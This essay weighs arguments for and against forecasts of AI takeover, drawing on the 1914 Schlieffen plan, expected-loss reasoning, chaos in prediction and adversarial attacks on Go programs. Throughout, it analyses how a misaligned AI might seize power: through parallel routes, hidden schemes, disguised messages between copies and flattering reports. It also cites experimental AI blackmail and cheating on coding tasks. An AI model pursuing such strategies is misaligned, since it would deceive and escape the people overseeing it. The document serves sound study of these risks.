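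Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, makes a similar argument in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). An AI drone swarm might quickly destroy a company of today's infantry, he writes, but by the time such swarms exist the infantry will probably have changed too. He treats lopsided contests like Cortés's against the peoples of Mexico as rare exceptions. But the forecasters are predicting such an exception, because they expect one side to improve faster than the other can adapt. Past wars between fairly equal armies can't show whether they are right.

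Weisiger's chief historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany misled the French and British about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood this sooner and moved forces there, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI might have identified the German plan as the best one available, but that the plan would still have been a gamble.

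This gamble succeeded, however, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. Germany had tried for a quick victory over France twice in a generation and won one only on the second attempt. The two campaigns suggest that a first blow can be decisive, but that planners can't be sure beforehand that it will be, even when the plan is good, because the result depends on what the enemy notices and when.

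Weisiger's other obstacles apply unevenly to an AI acting for itself. He argues that military victory often fails to bring political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also doubts that any message is persuasive enough to make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests, and expects people who suspect AI propaganda to resist harder. This is a serious problem for an AI that still needs human workers and allies, like those in Karnofsky's account. It matters much less to the AI at the end of *AI 2027*, which has robots to do the work and doesn't want to govern anyone. (He also thinks nuclear weapons would deter attacks on the states that have them, an argument about rival governments more than about takeover.)

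The charge of relying on a decisive first move therefore fits Bostrom's sudden worldwide attack quite well. It fits the race ending of *AI 2027* less well, because the decisive moves there come much earlier, in votes, contracts and advice that nobody recognises as an attack. A sceptic has to explain how people would defeat those moves, and the literature on battlefields is little help.

### Ten steps and five routes

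The third charge is false precision. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes that extrapolations like those in *AI 2027* look precise and scientific but are full of dubious assumptions. He thinks this "illusion of precision" serves companies and officials who gain from exaggerating what AI will do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, finds the story vivid, with flourishes that remind him of a thriller. Vividness can mislead because the details that make a story easier to picture also make it less likely.

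The same multiplication applies to the attack itself. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all ten work is about 35%, so an attacker who is confident of each step should still expect to fail. At 99% a step, the chance rises to about 90%, so two people who differ by only nine percentage points about each step can disagree widely about the takeover.

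The chance that all ten steps work depends on whether they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is so far ahead of people that each step has a 99% chance of working, and that otherwise each step has an 81% chance. Averaged over the two cases, any single step still has a 90% chance. But the chance that all ten work is now about 51%, because an AI that succeeds at the first few steps is probably the stronger one. The forecasters reason in roughly this way when they treat superintelligence as the one fact that makes everything after it easy. Sceptics who multiply the ten chances as if they were independent may be counting the same doubt several times.

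A defender can also reply that an AI need not depend on one chain of events. If it has five independent routes to power, each with a 35% chance of working, there is about an 88% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.65⁵). On this view, criticising the plot of *AI 2027* step by step does little to show that people are safe, because the AI could take another route. The argument that an AI needs to win in only one domain has the same form.

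But routes to power can fail together. An AI's biological, cyber and political plans might all depend on the same data centres and on its makers' continued trust. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of keeping both, every route fails without them, and each route has a 70% chance of working with them. Any one route then again has a 35% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is just under 50%, compared with 88% for independent routes, and adding a hundred more routes would barely raise it. If the AI has to try its routes one after another, the first failure may also warn people about the rest.

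Nobody has good estimates for any of these numbers, so nobody can use the arithmetic to work out how likely a takeover is. For the arithmetic to support their case, sceptics need to show that the obstacles are really separate or that every route has to get past the same safeguard, while defenders of the forecasts need to show that each route would still work if the others were discovered.

By 1914 the German staff had left themselves only one plan. It needed the Liège railways intact, a slow Russian mobilisation and a French army that stood and fought where the right wing could reach it. Even a step that succeeded could endanger the plan if it came late, because the Russians were assembling in the meantime. An AI whose position improves each month might lose little by running late, so a slip of a year or two would damage a forecast of takeover less than delay damaged the German plan.

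### From ability to effect

Lindsay also objects, more fundamentally, that machines can't take over the most important part of war. He describes military decisions using the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can use statistics to fill in missing information. But he argues that the judgement guiding the whole cycle, in which he includes goals, values and a sense of what things mean, remains as human as it was in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". He puts the chance that a single system will surpass people in every mental ability at approximately zero, whether by 2027, 2030 or 2041.

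This is a good argument against an army handing its strategy over to software, but it applies less well to a misaligned AI, which by definition pursues its own goals. If Lindsay is right that machines cannot have goals in the required sense, no AI will try to take over, and the comparison with 1914 is unnecessary. If an AI can pursue an aim for months without caring about it as a person would, it might not need what he calls judgement. Caring about the outcome doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since Kluck cared a great deal about winning and still turned southeast.

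Lindsay's earlier article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a more practical reason for doubt. It observes that commercial AI has plentiful data, many chances to practise and a legal system to operate in, while war is confusing, rare and lawless. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas objected that nobody could test the shield's software under realistic conditions before the day it had to work, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on that day. Programmers often made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

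An AI attempting a takeover would face much the same problem. It could rehearse in simulations, but these would be only as good as its model of how people and machines behave under attack, and it would have no earlier takeovers to learn from. Unlike Parnas's programmers, it might write code fast enough to make repairs during the attack. A takeover through years of ordinary influence would also leave plenty of time to correct mistakes, provided that none of them revealed what the AI was doing.

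The forecasters' general answer is that AI will outgrow such limits. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to researchers who expect AI to change the world slowly, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop. The forecasters expect the resulting systems to be so capable that calculations about what AI can't possibly do will no longer matter. If they are right about the loop, many of Lindsay's and Weisiger's examples will be out of date. But their forecast then depends almost entirely on one event, and they expect that event to remove the difficulties that come afterwards, much as the German staff expected victory in France to do.

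A related objection is that AI's effects on the world have so far lagged behind its test scores. A critic raised it in July 2026 against AI 2040, a newer scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", had paid him as a consultant to find fault with drafts. He thinks people shown today's scores ten or twenty years ago would have imagined a transformed world, perhaps with AIs holding great political power or having destroyed a large share of office jobs. He finds the actual effects underwhelming, apart from the AI companies' revenues, and says anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why the next decade won't show the same gap.

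He suggests several explanations. AI systems may rely more on memory than people do, so they do best on tasks close to their training and seem more general than they are. The slowest step in a business or laboratory may hold back the rest. Or many clever individuals may still not make much progress together, as he thinks has happened in psychology, where decades of work by able people have produced little robust understanding of the mind. The last explanation would be the strongest reason to doubt a takeover by hundreds of thousands of AI copies, which would have to cooperate on a long project as well as do well on tests.

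Kokotajlo denied that his team had accepted a sudden jump uncritically. He conceded that his 2021 scenario had overestimated AI persuasion, but said that AI companies' revenues had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted and that AI had added more to economic growth. He also argued that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. Another participant thought the critic had misjudged what earlier observers would have said. If they had been told that AI in 2026 could reliably finish programming tasks of about three hours, they might well have predicted something like the $100 billion that companies now earn from coding.

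Kokotajlo's answer supports the first half of *AI 2027* better than the second. One would expect to see revenue and faster research on the way to a superintelligence. But the scenario for 2028 also depends on factories producing a million robots a month and on officials letting an AI direct the factories' construction. Faster research inside an AI company is only indirect evidence that either would happen on time.

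## The reply that a warning is not a war plan

Defenders of the takeover forecasts reply that sceptics judge the forecasts by the wrong standard. A general needs his plan to work because he risks an army on it, but someone who warns of a disaster has to show only that it is likely enough to justify precautions. An engineer may be right to close a bridge that has a one in twenty chance of collapsing within a year, even though it will probably stay up.

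### When a small chance is enough

The usual rule is that a precaution is worthwhile when its cost, *C*, is less than the expected loss it would prevent, *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster and *L* is the loss it would cause. If a flood would do £100 million of damage to a town and a £1 million wall would keep the water out, the town should build the wall if the chance of a flood is above 1%. At 5%, the expected loss is £5 million, so the wall is worth building even though the town will probably never need it.

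A general with a 5% chance of victory has good reason to attack only if the gain from victory would be more than nineteen times the loss from defeat. Few victories are worth that much when defeat may ruin the country. By the same arithmetic, a 5% chance of disaster supports a warning, because an unnecessary precaution does fairly little harm, while a failed attack does a great deal.

Precautions seldom remove a risk entirely. If the wall only cut the chance of a flood from 5% to 4%, it would save an expected £1 million and the town would just break even. The expected saving is therefore the loss multiplied by the reduction in probability. A writer who gives only the chance of an AI takeover has not given enough to apply the rule, which also requires an estimate of that chance with the precaution in place.

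Some critics call this reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They worry that a large enough loss can make any probability seem important. A 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of gaining 10<sup>40</sup> of something has the same expected value as gaining 10<sup>20</sup> for certain, yet few people would treat the two as equal. The essay *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* concedes this, but points out that people routinely guard against risks of one in a million. An American driver has roughly that chance of dying on a fifty-mile trip, and most drivers wear seat belts. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who have learned to think with numbers can reason about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but struggle at around one in a billion, which is far below 5%.

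Many sceptics who use the word "Pascalian" are complaining instead that the 5% has no clear source. The rule can't resolve that complaint, and it hardly limits anyone who uses it when the loss is everyone's death. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.01% chance of a takeover that kills them all amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify very expensive measures. Almost any probability a forecaster chooses leads to the same advice, so the argument has to be about whether the danger is real and whether the proposed measures would reduce it.

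### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky has an argument for taking the danger seriously without believing any particular story about it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for either man, the best one he could find himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but he is confident that they will get there.

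Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website. They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but could easily predict that it would beat them. If a superintelligence is like Stockfish, proving that the biological weapon in *AI 2027* would fail rules out one move but does not change the expected result.

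The two also argue that the danger does not depend on a single chain of events. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute where both work, lists several advantages that an AI able to do science and engineering might have over people, and argues that some of them, such as speed or mathematical ability, would each be enough alone. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares, posting as So8res, wrote that most possible futures with such an AI end in ruin and only a narrow range lead to survival. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. That is a much bolder claim than the one about bridges and flood walls. It is a prediction that needs evidence, even if a much lower probability would have justified the same precautions.

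The airport example works because the passenger already knows that his friend wants to get to the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. In the case of AI, the dispute is over the first of these, what it wants. Stockfish tries to win because its programmers built it to. A superintelligence might achieve whatever goals it had, but it would take over only if those goals called for it, and the chess argument provides no evidence about what they would be.

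The starting position matters too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's DeepMind with an estimated Elo rating of about 3,500. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 would expect to score about 0.3% against AlphaZero in an even game. But each pawn is worth some 200 points, so AlphaZero without its queen might play at around 1,500, and the grandmaster would then expect to score about 99.7%. This estimate probably understates how well a program can play without its queen. Versions of another program, Leela, trained to play without a queen, have beaten grandmasters in fast games by setting traps and keeping the position complicated, which leads hurried opponents into mistakes.

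The AI in *AI 2027* starts at a disadvantage, since its makers could still switch it off in the autumn of 2027. The chess argument is quite convincing once the AI has robots and political influence, but sceptics mostly doubt that it would gain them.

Critics can also object that all the forecasts may assume a passive opponent. Showing that one weapon wouldn't work doesn't rule out the others, but if people would respond early and well, every route to takeover becomes less likely, including routes nobody has thought of. The chess argument is a poor answer to this objection, though it answers criticism of details well.

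### What could count against the warning

In his essay on Kasparov, Yudkowsky makes clear that he would be wrong if Kasparov lost or drew. The corresponding test for a superintelligence would be to build one and see whether it wins. Nobody who fears the result wants to run that test, so a useful one has to come earlier.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such test. They argue that nobody can check a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite worrying behaviour by existing AIs, including blackmail in experiments and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are human habits, so the evidence fits human drives better. This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but people with human drives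 went to war in 1914, so it is not very reassuring.

Barnett and colleagues also compare suspicion of well-behaved AIs to suspicion of a colleague who brings biscuits to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible. The comparison leaves out how much people know about colleagues in general, having watched millions of them share food harmlessly. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could win a conflict with humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect people to gain some relevant experience during a long middle stage, when AIs will be like a company such as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think people will be able to find and correct faults during this stage.

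A warning can be open to evidence. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that AIs built by current methods would attempt a takeover. If they would, she sees a 90% chance of catching one plotting against its makers within five years. If they would not, she still sees a 30% chance of an incident that looks like plotting. Five years without an incident should then lower her estimate from 20% to about 3%, while an incident should raise it to about 43%.

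If she believes that dangerous AIs would hide well, she might put the chance of catching one at only 50%. Five quiet years then lower her estimate only to 15%, and an incident raises it only to 29%. Assuming skilful concealment makes quiet years weaker evidence against the warning, but it also makes incidents weaker evidence for it. A defender who treats every quiet year as meaningless and every incident as proof is making inconsistent assumptions about concealment.

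Evidence about ability would be useful too. If AIs playing the attacker kept losing to prepared human defenders in realistic exercises, and larger models did no better than smaller ones, that would count against the forecasts regardless of the AIs' motives. Later models might still do better, so the evidence would not be conclusive.

Lindsay suspects that stories about superintelligence can fit any evidence because they contain contradictions, and he notes that anything can be derived from a contradiction. His examples come from a book co-written by Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state. In it, AI becomes a key source of order in the world and also destabilises it, and leaders can't trust their intelligence reports while machines kill with great precision. But these claims are not strictly contradictory. A technology could upset one order and then support another, as heavy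 artillery did. The claims are too vague to test, but that is a lesser fault, and forecasts that give dates partly avoid it.

### A best guess is not a worst case

*AI 2027* is much easier to test. It presents a best guess, so its defenders can't justify it as the kind of worst case a bridge engineer plans for. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that he had not written it to prove that everyone would die. When events go another way, a best guess loses more credit than a worst case, which is supposed to be unlikely.

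The forecasters never claimed to be sure of the date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that several newspapers had reported them as confident of 2027. Some newspapers had also exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds, by comparing 2027, their most likely single year, with their later medians. The two measures can differ widely. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the following eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

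The same post lists their past median forecasts for the arrival of AGI. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 when they published *AI 2027*. Estimates that move by decades in a few years are a weak basis for a schedule but a better one for precautions, because people who can't rule out an early date may need to prepare for one.

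*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but with even less guidance from the past. It defends the attempt by pointing to the American military's war games about Taiwan. On that account, the story is an exercise that shows where a danger might lie. But the expected-loss rule needs the probability of takeover by any route, and a single story can't supply it, even one written by carefully choosing the most likely step at each point.

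### The record of earlier warnings

If warnings of the worst are usually exaggerated, the probability used in the rule should be lower. Britain had many invasion scares before 1914. George Chesney's story *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) described a German conquest of England. In 1906 the *Daily Mail* serialised William Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, in which the German army's route was chosen to pass through towns where the paper hoped to gain readers. An official inquiry concluded in 1908 that invasion was not practicable while the Royal Navy controlled the sea. The fear persisted, and in August 1914 the government at first kept two of the expeditionary force's six infantry divisions at home, partly to guard against a landing. The army at Mons was therefore smaller than it might have been.

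In 1937 British planners estimated that a sixty-day German bombing campaign would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. They multiplied the expected weight of bombs by fifty casualties a ton, a figure based on a few raids in the First World War. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War, a tenth of the number the planners expected in two months. Hospitals sent home some 140,000 patients in September 1939 to make room for casualties who did not come.

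Like Schlieffen's plan, the bombing estimate underestimated the defence. The planners feared a "knock-out blow" that would decide the war at the start, and many people believed the politician Stanley Baldwin's claim in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Radar and fast fighters soon made this much less true. Calling a forecast a warning therefore does not make the comparison with 1914 irrelevant. The planners were wrong about Germany in 1939, but their fear of mass death from the air was not foolish, since a single American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 people.

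In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely sites, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

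Other warnings proved right. In the 1890s Jan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, argued that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and that a war between the great powers would end in stalemate and economic exhaustion. He predicted the western front better than the general staffs did, though he hoped governments would see the danger and keep the peace. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months. The WHO attributes about 15 million deaths to the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

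Many governments had expected influenza, and Britain's official inquiry later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. This supports the chess argument, because experts correctly predicted a disaster without knowing which virus would cause it. But such predictions have a limit, because a health ministry cannot work out what to stockpile just from knowing that some pandemic will come.

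We can't estimate how often warnings prove right from these cases, because nobody chose them at random. The cases people remember depend on their views, with sceptics recalling the missile gap and worriers the pandemic. Warnings that people act on may also look foolish afterwards. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software before the year 2000, very little went wrong, and people still argue over how much of the work was necessary. Even a sound warning of a 10% risk should come to nothing nine times in ten, and three such warnings, if independent, will all come to nothing about 73% of the time.

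That last excuse does not apply to the bombing estimate or the missile gap. The bombing planners estimated what would follow if Germany attacked in strength. Germany did, and their figure was far too high. The missile estimates concerned existing missiles, which satellites could count. Forecasts of AI takeover are harder to check than either estimate.

### Who gains from the alarm

The American Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, generally gave higher estimates of Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. Lindsay sees the same thing happening with AI. He uses the term "securitization" for presenting a problem as a security threat so that it receives urgent attention and money. In his example, people discussing hacking have focused on catastrophic cyberwar when the common problem is espionage.

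He names several groups that gain. AI companies call for safety rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet. Defence contractors and the officials who buy from them can point to a possible Chinese or Russian victory in the race for superintelligence. He quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion of investment in American data centres by 2029, and a McKinsey forecast of more than $5 trillion by 2030. In his view, promises of paradise and threats of apocalypse both help to sell AI because they make it sound immensely powerful.

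The idea that warnings are a sales pitch only partly fits who gives them. An effective pitch should appeal to every AI company, yet some have talked far less about catastrophe than others. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over its approach to safety and has criticised the company since. Critics of the warnings have interests too. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open their essay by noting that their own critics think this work will destroy the world.

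Motives don't settle whether a claim is true. Vaccine makers stood to gain from warnings of a pandemic, and the pandemic came. But a motive does affect how much to trust someone's unsupported word. If an executive would call his product dangerous whether or not it was, his warning should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate of the danger. Lindsay's charge is therefore a good reason to ignore unsupported warnings from people who stand to gain, but not a reason to think the danger smaller than the other evidence suggests. An argument that anyone can check, such as Karnofsky's calculation of how many copies of an AI its developer could run, is just as strong or weak whoever makes it.

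### Mobilisation as a precaution

The flood wall example makes precaution look easier than it often is, because rivers don't react to walls. In July 1914 the Russian government was preparing for a war it hoped to avoid. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia's generals pressed to mobilise early because they knew their army would need weeks to assemble. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, withdrew the order that night and approved it again the next day. He told the German emperor that it was technically impossible to stop the preparations, but promised that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks continued.

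Russia could have kept a mobilised army behind its border for weeks, but Germany's war plan left no room for such a wait. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising within twelve hours, and on 1 August it declared war. Historians still dispute how much blame the Russian decision deserves, but a mobilisation that Russia could defend as a precaution helped bring about the war it was meant to guard against.

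The expected-loss rule can allow for this, but only if its user remembers that the precaution may change the probability. Let the loss from a war be 100, and let the chance of war be 30% if a country does nothing. Mobilising raises the chance to 60% but cuts the loss by a quarter, because the army is ready. The expected loss rises from 30 to 45, even if mobilising costs nothing. A worse war strengthens the case against mobilising, because the gap between the two expected losses grows in proportion, though a person who thinks only about the size of the disaster will draw the opposite conclusion.

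In *AI 2027*, a committee votes to keep using Agent-4, partly as a precaution against China. Officials believe that slowing down would give up the lead unless they sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The precaution gives Agent-4, which is misaligned, the time it needs. Attacking a rival's data centres would be a more drastic precaution, and it might start a war between nuclear powers even if the rival's AI would never have attempted a takeover.

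Many other measures threaten nobody. A government that tests how to shut down its own data centres, or improves the ventilation in its hospitals, gives a rival no reason to attack, and can stop if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Even a small and doubtful probability of takeover may be enough to justify such measures. A halt to AI development is harder to judge. If both sides can verify it, neither has much cause for alarm, but a government that suspects the other of cheating may secretly resume development and rush it.

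## The reply that a superhuman planner would avoid the errors

Some defenders accept that a takeover would need a plan, but deny that an AI would plan as badly as the German General Staff. Schlieffen and Moltke were able men, but they worked with a small staff and slow communications. A superintelligence would by definition plan far better than either.

### What a better planner could do

The German staff had only one plan in 1914, partly because each plan took so much work to prepare. Officers spent much of each year revising the railway timetable. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself could keep hundreds of plans up to date, including some it never expected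 to use, and could test each one against a model of how its opponents think.

A superhuman planner could also change plans more easily. A chess program searches again from the current position at every move and drops an attack as soon as it finds something better, while human players tend to choose a strategy and stick to it. Armies need a plan simple enough for many people to understand, but copies of an AI could follow a complicated plan that changed every hour, because each could read the latest version in full. They might approach each government differently and pursue only the approaches that worked. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes requires only enough copies working together, not a better planner.

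Yudkowsky and Soares extend their comparison with Stockfish on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that when a better chess player makes a surprising move, he has probably seen a consequence of the rules that his opponent missed. A general who thinks he sees a blunder in a superintelligence's plan might therefore have misunderstood the plan.

In chess, though, both players can see the whole position, and the better player wins by working out more of what follows from it. Moltke could not see where the French divisions were, and he could not have deduced it from the rules of war, however well he reasoned. The chess argument is strongest where success depends on reasoning, as in designing a weapon or finding a flaw in software, and weaker where it depends on facts the planner cannot observe.

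The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a related objection, that many problems grow so much harder with size that extra computing power soon achieves little. One of its replies is that a small advantage in intelligence can produce disproportionately large gains. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 small, independent contests will win the majority of them about 84% of the time. Germany staked almost everything on one campaign, in which the same edge would have given it only a 55% chance. An AI that built up influence through many small dealings would gain much more from that edge, provided that it could survive losing nearly half of them.

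A superhuman planner might not be able to keep revising its plans after failures if each failure could expose it. An AI with 1,000 secret schemes under way, each with a 0.5% chance of giving it away, has less than a 1% chance of keeping them all hidden (0.995<sup>1000</sup>). It could drop the riskiest schemes, or make them look unrelated so that people who discovered one learned little about the rest. But unlike a chess program, it would still risk alarming people whenever it changed its plans.

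The first AIs able to do serious harm may be poor planners. An AI could be excellent at programming or biology and still do badly when a long plan goes wrong halfway through. The reply is about a superhuman planner, so it doesn't cover an earlier attempt by a weaker AI.

### Five causes of failure

Better planning would have helped with some of the German errors much more than with others.

| Cause | Example from 1914 | What a much better planner would change |
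|---|---|---|
| Biased judgement | The staff kept the forty days after learning that Russia could mobilise faster | Reduces it, if training rewards accurate estimates |
| Institutional interest | The General Staff's standing depended on having a plan for victory | Little by itself; the result depends on what the copies want |
| Slow communication | Moltke had to send Hentsch by car to learn the state of his armies | Removes most of it while the networks work |
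| Missing information | Kluck did not know how strong Maunoury's army was | Reduces it |
| An opponent free to choose | Joffre built a new army and turned to attack | Leaves it, though a good model of the opponent helps |

An AI would gain most in communication. Hentsch left Luxembourg on 8 September and reached Kluck's headquarters around the middle of the next day. Copies of an AI could exchange the same reports in a fraction of a second. They would lose some of this advantage while in hiding, because they would have to disguise their messages or send fewer. They could lose nearly all of it if people cut the networks.

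Biased judgement is harder to correct, because the German planners often had the right facts. Schlieffen thought of the French counter-move, and the staff knew about the Russian railways. They gave this knowledge too little weight, perhaps because taking it seriously would have left them without a plan. An AI might be less prone to wishful thinking if it had learned by comparing millions of its predictions with the results, but more prone to it if its training had rewarded confident answers instead.

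Copies of an AI have no careers or regiments to protect, which should remove many of the interests that distort advice in an army. But copies trained the way Agent-4 is in *AI 2027* might learn to give people flattering reports, and then do the same with each other. The copy in charge would then be no better informed than a general whose officers tell him what he wants to hear, and making all the copies smarter would not necessarily help.

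The last two causes are easy to confuse. On 5 September, Kluck might have found out the size of Maunoury's army with more aircraft or better spies. On 20 August nobody could have found it out, because Joffre did not order the army's formation until five days later. A planner who knew Joffre well could at most have guessed what he would do. Schlieffen's exercise shows that such a guess was possible.

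### Twelve bounces

Some events are hard to predict even when nobody is trying to be unpredictable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Most children learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Machines have far surpassed people at chess, but no intelligence can plan a game of pinball beyond the first few bounces.

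The reason is chaos, a technical term for motion in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, because a ball that hits a curved surface slightly to one side leaves at a noticeably different angle. After *n* bounces, an initial uncertainty *e* has grown to about *e* × 5<sup>*n*</sup>.

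Suppose the disks are 2.4 centimetres across and a player knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows as wide as a disk before the fourth bounce, and after that the player cannot tell where the ball will go. If he measures a thousand times more precisely, to a tenth of a micrometre, he can follow the ball until just before the eighth bounce. If he measures a thousand times more precisely again, to the size of an atom, the prediction fails at the twelfth. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about four bounces, and nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom. A better mind would not help either, since the player already knows the rules of motion.

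Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the idea more widely. They point out that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when the seasonal average is a better guide. They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long. They say these questions about the brain are at least partly unsolved, and acknowledge that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict what it will do next. An AI might still be able to predict how a thousand voters would respond to an advertisement, even if it could not predict how one official would vote.

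Estimates of the limit on prediction can also be too pessimistic. Meteorologists have long put the limit for weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports accurate results for at least 33 days, using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions. These were hindcasts, predictions of weather that had already happened, so the researchers could look for starting conditions that led to the right outcome, which a forecaster cannot do. The gains were smaller when the researchers put the same starting conditions into a second weather model, so part of the improvement probably came from correcting errors peculiar to the first. But if the starting conditions exist, someone might find a way to measure them better, which would make a month's warning of a storm more plausible.

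Critics mostly accept the calculation about pinball but reject the conclusion about intelligence. In the online discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one points out that professionals can keep a ball in play for a very long time. Heninger himself notes that they catch it with the flippers and repeatedly send it up the same safe ramp, avoiding the part of the table where it bounces unpredictably. The critic adds that fast control can make up for poor prediction. Nobody can forecast the motion of the hot gas in a fusion reactor far ahead, but automatic systems hold it in place by correcting it many times a second. A player who cared only about the score could also open the machine and change the number.

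*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not plan either, yet they run railways and win wars. To show that a superintelligence could plan little better than people, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and nobody has shown this.

The critics are right that a planner can often avoid what it can't predict. Moltke was in trouble in September because he could neither predict events nor control them quickly. His reports were days old, and his armies were too tired to respond quickly to new orders. An AI with its own robots and sensors could correct itself constantly, but one that still worked through people would have to wait, perhaps for months, to see whether a law passed or a factory opened. Unlike in pinball, an AI's opponents could also make its surroundings less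 predictable on purpose.

### The hole in a superhuman Go program

The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that competition removes exploitable weaknesses, so players make fewer mistakes as they improve. If that were always true, a superhuman planner would have few faults for people to find.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available and a far better player than any human. This attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's response to any position but had no access to the network's internals.

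Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It got KataGo to end the game early while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers blocked this method with a simple rule and trained another attacker, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, this attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

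The attacker was not a better player, since human amateurs beat it easily. The trick also worked on several other leading Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training, and the improved version never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. Against a version from May 2024 that searched about 65,000 positions a move, another attacker won 56% of games, again by capturing a ring.

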